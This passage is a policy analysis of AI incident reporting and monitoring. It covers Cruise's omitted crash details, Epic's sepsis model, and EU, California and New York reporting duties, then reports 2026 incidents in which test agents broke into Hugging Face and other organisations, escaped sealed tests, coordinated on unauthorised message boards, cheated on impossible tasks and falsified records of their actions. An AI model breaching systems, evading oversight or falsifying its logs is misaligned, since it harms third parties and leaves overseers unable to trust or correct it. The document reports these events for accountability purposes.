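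NHTSA can investigate such behaviour whether or not there was a crash, but the agency has to learn of it first. Emergency crews and bus drivers can complain to the authorities. No comparable statistics exist for human drivers, so it is hard to judge how heavily to weigh these failures against Waymo's lower crash rate.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, with her still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but did not mention the dragging.

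Cruise left out the part of the crash that revealed the most about its software. A human driver might also have been unable to avoid a person thrown in front of the car, but would probably have realised she was underneath it before driving on. An engineer or regulator who read only Cruise's report would have had no reason to look for this fault.

Regulators learned the truth because they obtained the full video from the car's cameras. California suspended Cruise's permits that month. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and it paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had submitted a false report. These sums were small for a subsidiary of General Motors, which had spent billions on Cruise. Losing its permits and the public's trust did much more damage. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

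A dishonest report about a street crash is unusually easy to expose, because there may be witnesses, video, and police and hospital records. Even so, the regulator had to compare the report with other evidence. If a reporting rule gave the regulator no access to the underlying records, the regulator would have to rely on the company's honesty when the company has most reason to lie.

Ordinary under-reporting is harder to detect than a false account of a famous crash. Teoh and colleagues judged that 35% of Cruise's reported crashes were, or might have been, serious enough to report to the police, compared with 18% to 19% for other companies. The difference could mean that Cruise's cars had worse crashes or that the company reported fewer minor ones.

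### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of an AI system in medical use was discovered through a hospital's own records. Epic, which supplies electronic patient records to many American hospitals, included a model in its software that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals could turn it on without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medicines and medical devices.

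In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model's scores for 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the patients' 38,455 hospital stays.

The researchers used a standard measure of accuracy: the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but they found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, yet it raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who developed sepsis.

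Part of the explanation may be that one of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. A doctor who orders them for suspected sepsis already knows about the danger, so an alert that follows the order can look accurate in old records without helping anyone. Epic objected that the researchers had not adjusted the model to the hospital, as customers should before using it.

In 2022 Epic changed the model's definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on antibiotic orders, and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before use. Those changes addressed much of the criticism, but the study of the old version cannot show how well the new one works.

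The researchers could do the study without access to the model's inner workings because the hospital had the model's scores and a record of who became ill. Another hospital with the same software could have done the study earlier, but nobody was required to do it or to publish the result.

### Why most AI devices have no adverse-event reports

Manufacturers must normally tell the FDA within 30 days if one of their medical devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries that they connect with a device. Doctors and patients can report problems voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

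In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) searched this database for reports on about 950 AI devices that the FDA had allowed onto the market from 2010 to 2023. A few products accounted for most of the reports, and most devices had none. They concluded that the system was inadequate for judging whether AI devices are safe and effective.

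Some of the devices without reports may never have hurt anyone. But the trigger for reporting suits a pump that breaks better than software that gives a wrong answer. Suppose a program that looks for tumours in scans misses one, and the radiologist misses it too. When the patient is diagnosed a year later, it's possible that nobody will go back to the scan, and if someone does, the mistake might look like the radiologist's.

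Even a full set of reports might not reveal a decline in the program's performance. If the program finds 90% of tumours when it works properly, one patient in ten with a tumour will get a false all-clear. If it starts finding only 80%, twice as many will. But a single missed tumour doesn't show that the program has got worse, and the manufacturer can truthfully say that it never promised to find them all. Detecting the decline requires knowing how many of the patients whose scans the program read had tumours, and the FDA's database does not contain that number.

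Few manufacturers appear to have a plan for collecting such data. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after release. The true share could be higher, because the figure depends on what manufacturers disclosed, and some plans may not be carried out.

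The FDA has shown interest in closing the gap. In December 2024 it completed guidance on plans that let manufacturers get advance approval for specified software changes. Draft guidance the following month encouraged manufacturers to describe how they would monitor a device's performance in use. In September 2025 the agency asked the public how best to measure that performance and detect a decline. None of these steps requires manufacturers to publish their results.

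### How a hospital could detect a decline

Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to replace occasional manual checks with formal statistical tests that have a known chance of a false alarm. They distinguish three changes that can make a model less reliable. The patients may change, for example if the hospital starts treating older people. The disease may become more or less common, as flu does with the seasons. Or the same symptoms and test results may come to mean something different, perhaps because doctors have changed how they treat or diagnose a condition.

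Their procedure first compares data from before and after release to look for such changes. If it finds one, it tests whether the model's performance has fallen by more than the hospital is willing to tolerate. In their notation, *M*₀ is performance before release, *M*₁ is performance afterwards and *τ* is the largest acceptable fall. The test raises an alarm if there is strong evidence that

*M*₀ − *M*₁ > *τ*.

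The last step is to look for the groups of patients most affected, because a good average can hide a sharp decline among, say, patients with kidney disease.

Comparing patients' ages or blood pressures is easy, since the hospital already records them. Testing the model's performance also requires the correct answers, which can be scarce. Suppose a sepsis model found 80% of cases at launch, and the hospital will tolerate a fall of five percentage points. If the model now finds only 70%, the hospital would need about 480 confirmed sepsis cases to have an 80% chance of showing that the fall exceeds this limit, using a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At ten confirmed cases a week, this would take about 11 months. Accepting a higher risk of false alarms would shorten the wait, but staff may start to ignore the alarms.

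A hospital may record a successful sepsis alert as a false alarm if the alert prompts a doctor to treat an infection early and the patient never develops sepsis. To separate such cases from real false alarms, the hospital would need a comparison group, such as patients whose doctors did not see the scores. Withholding scores may be hard to justify once doctors believe the model works.

Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that several of these problems remain unsolved, including the shortage of right answers to check predictions against and the choice of a test for data with many variables. They exclude language models because, they argue, monitoring is difficult enough for models that make a single kind of prediction.

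### What a general chatbot lacks

The two fields differ from each other almost as much as they differ from chatbots:

| | Driverless cars | AI medical devices | General chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A crash above a set threshold while the system was on | A death, serious injury or malfunction that someone connects with the device | Usually no visible event |
| Exposure | Miles, which Waymo volunteers | Patients or scans, which manufacturers rarely publish | Conversations, which the developer can count |
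| How anyone learns what really happened | Damage, injuries, police reports and video | Later diagnoses in patients' records | Mostly from life outside the conversation |
| What outsiders can see | Crash reports, with some items removed | Adverse-event reports; patients' records if a hospital agrees | The product itself, and whatever the developer releases |

The trigger for a report is the hardest of these to copy. A collision is easy to identify, and the car's sensors can show whether the software was driving. A chatbot's developer sees only the conversation and a hospital sees only the illness that follows, so both may be unaware that there is anything to report. Legislators who write reporting duties for general-purpose models still have to define a serious incident.

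A driverless car also has one main task, and human drivers are a natural comparison. According to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, older medical programs had narrow tasks, such as finding lung cancer on a scan, while a general model may have hundreds or thousands. A general model would need a separate benchmark for each important task.

Exposure, meaning how much people use a system, should be the easiest missing figure to supply. A chatbot developer already counts its conversations, just as Waymo counts its miles, and could publish totals by subject without revealing what anyone wrote.

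A narrower product could provide data much closer to the data on driverless cars. A pharmacy chain knows when its chatbot discussed two medicines with a customer and, if she agrees to linking the chat to her pharmacy records, whether she later collected both. The chain could report every case in which the chatbot approved a dangerous combination that the chain then dispensed, along with how many times customers asked about combining medicines. It would have to look for such cases itself instead of waiting for complaints.

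## Reporting duties for general-purpose AI in Europe and the United States

A robotaxi company must report a serious crash whether or not its software was to blame. Developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, have much narrower reporting duties. The European Union's took effect in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. The United States has no federal equivalent, since the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary.

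### The European duty to report serious incidents

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with *systemic risk*, meaning that their advanced capabilities could do serious damage across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, quotes Article 55, which requires developers of these models to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and sometimes to national authorities.

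The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The deadlines come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Commission accepts it as a way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. A company that has signed must send its first report within:

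- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law.

The company must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm, even indirectly. The first report names the model and describes the harm, the people affected and the chain of events. Updates follow at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of the company resolving the incident. The final report must include the inputs and outputs that contributed to the harm and any related pattern of near misses. The AI Incident Database has far less information about Sullivan & Cromwell's invented citations, and does not have the name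 of the model.

These periods start only when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A developer could avoid many reports by not looking for incidents. The Code is meant to prevent this by requiring developers to review police and press reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users and the companies that build on their models how to report an incident. A newspaper story about a death could therefore start the ten-day period, but the period would not start if nobody connected the death with a chatbot.

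### What developers must monitor

The Code also requires companies to monitor models after release, to check whether their systemic risks are still acceptable. It lists 11 example methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws, and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. Companies must take the list into account but do not have to use any particular method. A company that runs its own product on the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, must monitor the model within that product.

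Companies must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code's safe harbour, a company may not sue these evaluators or retaliate by technical means, presumably including closing their accounts, as long as the evaluators meet conditions such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing confidential user data. The company normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

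This is stronger protection than most of the voluntary promises that Longpre and colleagues criticised. But the company still selects the evaluators, using criteria it must publish, and it can refuse access if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed. The evaluators get access to the model but not to records of how people use it.

### High-risk systems

Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act apply to uses of AI that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. Under Article 73, the provider must report any serious incident to the national authority where it happened, normally within 15 days, or sooner if it involves a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure.

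The high-risk rules were generally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws. Articles 72 and 73 can have little practical effect until the rules apply.

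Most of the available advice on what counts as a serious incident concerns these later duties. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on Article 73, but the law firm Freshfields notes that it does not address the separate duty for general-purpose models. Another firm, Latham & Watkins, observed that the Code also leaves the criteria for reporting unclear, which gives developers some leeway.

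Unless the pharmacy chatbot counts as a medical device or another high-risk system, the pharmacy chain would have no duty under Article 73 to report a customer's poisoning. The developer of the underlying model would have to report it under Article 55, but only if it heard about the case.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Before or at release, the developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses, supported languages and any restrictions on use. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must add a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not require developers to publish anything about how people use the model.

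After release, the developer must report *critical safety incidents* to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law defines four kinds:

- theft of, unauthorised access to or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

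A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

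New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that large developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers.

| | EU, Article 55 and the Code | EU, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
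|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental rights law; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach | The same, except that cybersecurity breaches are not listed separately | Death or injury through stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception by a model | Similar to California's |
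| Who reports to whom | Developer to the AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Provider of a high-risk system to a national authority | Developer to the Office of Emergency Services | Large developer to the state |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days | 2 to 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | National penalties, with the same maximum for many breaches | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
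| What the public will see | Summaries of risk assessments, where necessary, but no incident reports | No incident reports | A yearly summary without company names, from 2027 | A yearly report by the new office |

### A sudden event

Suppose an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own, breaks into a hospital's computer network. The hospital's systems fail for a day, and two patients die.

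In Europe, the agent's developer would have to report the cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and the deaths within ten. If the failure counted as a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the deadline would be two days. Article 73 would apply only if the agent was part of a high-risk system.

In California, the developer would have to report the two deaths within 15 days if the user had lost control of the agent. If a criminal had told the agent to attack the hospital, the developer would probably not have to report it, because nobody had lost control of the agent and two deaths are far below the threshold for a catastrophe. The result would probably be similar in New York. In both states, the developer would have to report an attack that killed 60 people if the agent had acted without meaningful human oversight, whoever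 had started the attack.

### A slow harm

Suppose an update makes a chatbot agree with its users too readily, as happened with GPT-4o in April 2025, before any of these duties applied. Suppose also that, over six months, 100,000 Europeans lose an average of €300 each by acting on bad plans the chatbot praised, another 30 go to hospital with delusions it encouraged, and two kill themselves.

Under the Code, the developer would have to report the two deaths and probably the 30 hospital cases, if it learned of them and suspected that the chatbot had contributed. It would not have to report the change in the chatbot's behaviour. It would also not have to report the €30 million that users lost, because no single loss counts as serious harm to property. The AI Office could therefore receive 32 reports without learning that one update connected them, unless the developer had found the pattern and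 included it.

In California, the developer would not have to report any of this, even if 60 people had died by suicide. The harm came from thousands of separate conversations rather than a single incident, and flattery is not among the three kinds of conduct that make a risk catastrophic under state law.

In the harm formula, the laws set a minimum for *s*, the harm from one failure, and exclude every context below it, however large *n* and *p* are. This makes sense for incident reports because regulators can investigate a few dozen deaths but not every bad answer. If every failure had to be reported, a billion answers would produce more than a million reports at GPT-5.4's rate of unsafe sexual content.

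A lower threshold would therefore be a poor way to detect slow harm. Regular measurements across all users would work better, and the Code's monitoring duties could provide them if developers had to treat excessive agreement as a systemic risk. The Code gives public mental health as an example of what such a risk might affect. It also requires every signatory to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, biological and similar weapons, loss of control, and cyberattacks.

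But a developer could argue that neither applies. The Code describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers, whereas a flattering chatbot has only learned what its users like. A systemic risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can flatter people too. A critic could reply that a more capable model is more persuasive and remembers more about its user. The text is unclear on this point, so the answer depends largely on how the AI Office interprets it.

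### Data for outside researchers

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers slow harm more directly. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess their risks to society every year and reduce them, without waiting for an incident. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under these rules (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

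ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to become a "very large online search engine" in the EU, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI had reported an average of 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function over six months, more than three times the threshold for that status. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra rules and risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue if it does not. It must assess risks that include effects on minors and on users' physical and mental wellbeing. An independent auditor will check its compliance every year.

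Article 40 of the DSA lets outside researchers request data from these services. They apply to the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base, which for ChatGPT is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who is paying for the work, show that they can protect the data, and promise to publish the results free of charge. The project must study risks to society in the EU or the company's efforts to reduce them. If the regulator approves the application, it orders the company to provide the data. The company can ask for changes if it does not have the data or if access would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must propose an alternative.

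A researcher could, for example, ask how the share of European users with signs of emotional reliance changed after each update. They could also ask for the error rates missing from OpenAI's October 2025 estimates. A regulator decides who qualifies, unlike in Anthropic's pilot, so a critic with no ties to OpenAI has the same right to apply as anyone else.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the rules cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which only a fraction of its users use. But the Commission, as quoted in Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, describes ChatGPT as a whole as a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. Its reasoning also gives it power to investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and, where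 applicable, related systems. The difference matters because a conversation about suicide may never trigger a web search, so if researchers could get data only on searches, they would miss many of the conversations that caused alarm in 2025.

No other chatbot has such a designation of its own, but the rules can apply to one that is part of a designated service, such as Copilot in Microsoft's search engine Bing. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* predicts that other assistants that search the web will also be designated if enough Europeans use them. The rules might not cover a companion chatbot that never searches the web, even if it had 100 million users.

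### What the duties have produced so far

The public cannot tell how well incident reporting works, because the reports are confidential. SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. The first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, and none is listed yet on the state's tracking page, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. In Europe, the Commission has published a template for incident reports, but neither the Act nor the Code requires it to publish the reports.

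The Commission has had little time to enforce the duties on developers of general-purpose models. It could not fine them until 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. It has had longer to enforce the DSA, and Search Engine Journal puts the total fines under that law at €870 million, including €550 million for the shopping site AliExpress in July 2026. In March 2024 the Commission used the DSA to ask Google Search, Bing and six platforms how they were managing the risks of generative AI. Two months later, it threatened Microsoft with a fine for failing to answer fully about Bing.

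The clearest evidence on compliance with the AI Act comes from the duty to publish a summary of training data, because anyone can check whether a summary exists, whereas incident reports are confidential. Since August 2025, developers have had to publish this summary for each new general-purpose model, following the Commission's template. Developers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027.

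*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published the required summary of their training data. Some companies had included a paragraph or two on training data in other documents, much less than the template requires. The exemption for older models did not cover GPT-5, which OpenAI released a few days after the duty began.

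The researchers graded five existing summaries, and all passed except Microsoft's for its Phi model. The summary for Apertus, from the Swiss AI project, got the highest grade in every category. Companies with far more staff and money therefore have a weak excuse if they say a summary is too difficult to produce, though a large developer's data may be more complicated and its lawyers more worried about copyright claims.

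Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that companies were taking advantage of the year without fines. Their findings show how companies behaved when they could not be fined, and that behavior may have changed since August. Incident reporting also began without fines. If some of the largest developers did not publish a document that anyone could see was missing, it would be unwise to assume that they reported every incident that only they knew about.

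The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to disclose how many people in the EU use them, so OpenAI published a figure of 159.1 million for search alone. This is only a count of users, but it shows that a simple legal duty can obtain usage data that voluntary disclosure has not.

OpenAI will also have to publish its risk assessments and audit results, with confidential parts removed. The first platforms under these rules published theirs about 15 months after the assessments were due. With a similar delay, OpenAI would publish those for ChatGPT in the spring of 2028.

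### Objections to the rules

Companies can reasonably complain about the burden of reporting. The attack on the hospital could require separate reports to Brussels, Sacramento and Albany, with different definitions and deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours, five days and ten days. Latham & Watkins warn that the Code's detailed requirements may conflict with a company's existing procedures. The law firm act legal expects the effort to be significant, although it thinks it will pay off in the long run.

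Legislators have tried to limit this burden. California's fines apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, and the state can let developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead, if one is ever adopted. The Code lets small companies provide less detail in their assessments and lets any company put several similar incidents in one report. California's penalty may be too small to matter to large developers, since a fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that could receive one.

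Another objection is that the rules came too early. Gauci (2026), in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, points out that the AI Act requires monitoring even though NIST's survey found no validated methods or agreed measures for it. Companies might spend money on monitoring that satisfies a regulator without detecting much harm. This is a strong objection to detailed rules on how to measure gradual declines in performance, and it supports the EU's decision to delay its high-risk rules.

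The lack of validated methods is a weaker objection to incident reporting, since a company does not need a statistical method to report that someone has died. Waiting for better methods could also delay their development, because researchers need data from systems in use to develop them. California's law provides for an annual review from 2027, in which the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of the models and developers covered. The review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so it may leave the catastrophe threshold unchanged.

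Critics object to the secrecy. CalMatters (2025), a Californian news organisation, noted that the state's yearly summary will not identify the models behind the incidents. A hospital choosing between two models could read about a death caused by one of them without knowing which one was responsible. Journalists could not check whether a company had left the worst part of an incident out of its report, as Cruise did in 2023.

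The legislature made incident reports confidential because they may contain information that threatens public safety or hampers the response. An account of how someone used a model to attack a power station could help another attacker. Confidentiality may also make companies more willing to describe their mistakes, and under the Code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Regulators can act on unpublished reports, and California's officials may pass reports to the legislature and the federal government.

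These are good reasons to keep parts of a report secret, especially while an attack is still possible, but they do not justify hiding every model's name indefinitely. NHTSA names the manufacturer in the crash reports it publishes. AI regulators could likewise publish reports with the developer's name after a delay, and withhold a whole report only if even a shortened version would be dangerous.

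## The agent break-ins of 2026 and what outside investigators were allowed to see

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of the model-sharing website Hugging Face. A series of admissions about similar incidents followed. California's reporting law covers loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, and the public has learned about these cases mainly from the developers, the affected organisations and a few outsiders to whom the developers gave access.

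### Who knew what, and when

Four dates show how promptly a developer disclosed a break-in: when it happened, and when the developer, the victim and the public each learned of it. The Hugging Face case is the most fully documented. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and the outside investigators' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

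| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | The agents get into Hugging Face's systems | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | 9 |
| 29 July | OpenAI agrees terms for an outside investigation | 18 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports | 46 |

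Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack without OpenAI's help and announced it four days before OpenAI worked out who was behind it. OpenAI acknowledged its agents' role in late July, so it did not hide the matter for long once it knew, but it had failed to notice the problem sooner. Agents in training had been leaving one another messages on unauthorised message boards since May, and the board at the centre of the attack was still receiving entries on 19 July.

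The early disclosure also gave a poor idea of the scale. Until the August reports, people believed that one or two agents had carried out the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The investigators counted about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that had used the board.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how the models got out of the tests, which were supposed to be sealed. The public therefore learned of the earliest tests three to four months after they took place. Whether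 that delay reflects badly on Anthropic's monitoring or on its candour depends on when it discovered the break-ins. Discovering an April break-in on 29 July would mean slow monitoring but prompt disclosure, while knowing about it in April would mean that Anthropic had withheld the information for about three months.

Accounts of other cases often give a total instead of dates. The Decoder reported that the non-profit METR had documented dozens of earlier incidents across the major AI companies. They appear in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. In November, California sued OpenAI and alleged that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, which reports the lawsuit, also mentions a break-in at an Australian government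 website. These totals suggest that the Hugging Face attack was not an isolated event, but they don't show how soon the victims found out.

### Harm before release

In these cases, the agents did damage during tests, which are supposed to find faults before they hurt anyone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, and about 95% of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI said it did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, but OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

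No amount of monitoring ChatGPT would have caught these incidents, because none of them happened there. They are also weak evidence about how ChatGPT behaves. According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the product's normal setup. Even that lower rate could matter across hundreds of millions of users, although few of them give ChatGPT the kind of task that led to the attack.

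Developers therefore need to monitor their internal use of AI as well as their products, and outsiders who want to judge the risk need figures on how much AI is used in both. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents in the test, so only a small minority found the message board.

### Six days at OpenAI

On 28 July METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate such incidents. METR argued that companies should log them systematically, and that independent researchers should investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. The researchers would examine the agents' transcripts (records of what the agents did and wrote), interview staff, and study how training might have encouraged the behaviour.

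The next day, OpenAI agreed terms with METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt was Redwood's chief scientist. They took no payment from OpenAI, but it gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, worth about $400,000 by their estimate.

The agreement listed seven questions. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed. (It had. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the permitted way, which led agents to look for ways to cheat.)

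Everything else was out of scope, including how training had produced the behaviour, whether it fitted a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got, and whether the company's own investigation and repairs were adequate. Although the investigators could report a great deal about what the agents did, they could report very little about OpenAI's conduct.

The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way cannot show what share of agents joined the attack, because it tends to leave out those that did not. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts for the third visit, this time of agents that had used the message board. Some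 of these were already in the first set, so the total was about 1,300. Wijk and colleagues then picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity.

They also received about 1.2 million entries from the board and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. But they could only ask the company for data, not search its systems themselves, and they could not question the main model involved. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't question it either.

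A team of three could not have read all the material. Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading. Even if the transcripts had averaged only a million tokens each, three people working full time would have needed about 11 years to read them.

The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis, including errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. Wijk and colleagues warn that the model often uncritically took the side of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so their account may present the agents' motives too favorably. They saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but doubted they would have noticed if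 it had.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler falsification. Most transcripts were also missing some of the agent's activity. These problems cast more doubt on the account of what the agents were trying to do than on the counts of agents and messages, which the investigators could check against both the board and the transcripts.

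### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It withheld, for example, some details of how the research model was trained and used. The investigators said that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

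These terms were looser than those in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text of METR's (2026) published summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators praised the access they eventually got in August and stood by their findings. But according to Reuters, they also said that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and that this risk had influenced their drafting, editing and redacting. Even with a list of redactions, readers cannot tell what the investigators chose not to write.

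OpenAI published its own report on the same day, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The report drew partly on the outside investigation, but the investigators had not seen it beforehand, and their agreement did not cover checking its claims.

### Promises in September

The attack prompted public argument about embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with some of an employee's access. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit them and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access", and the company soon added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

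Six days later Anthropic chose its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty would lead the work. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic would fund Accenture's work directly, but said the money should eventually come from governments or a shared pool. One aim, quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, was to let evaluators "verify that it is keeping its safety commitments".

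On the same day, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published their minimum conditions for such work. They said evaluators should not belong to a leading AI company, do other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on their findings. The signatories, who later numbered over 200, also wanted evaluators to have broad access, control of their findings and protection from retaliation. Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business, because it and Anthropic had announced a joint business group in December 2025.

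METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and by August it had raised commitments of about $71 million from other sources. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. AI safety research is a small field, and it may be hard to find people who can do this work and have no such ties.

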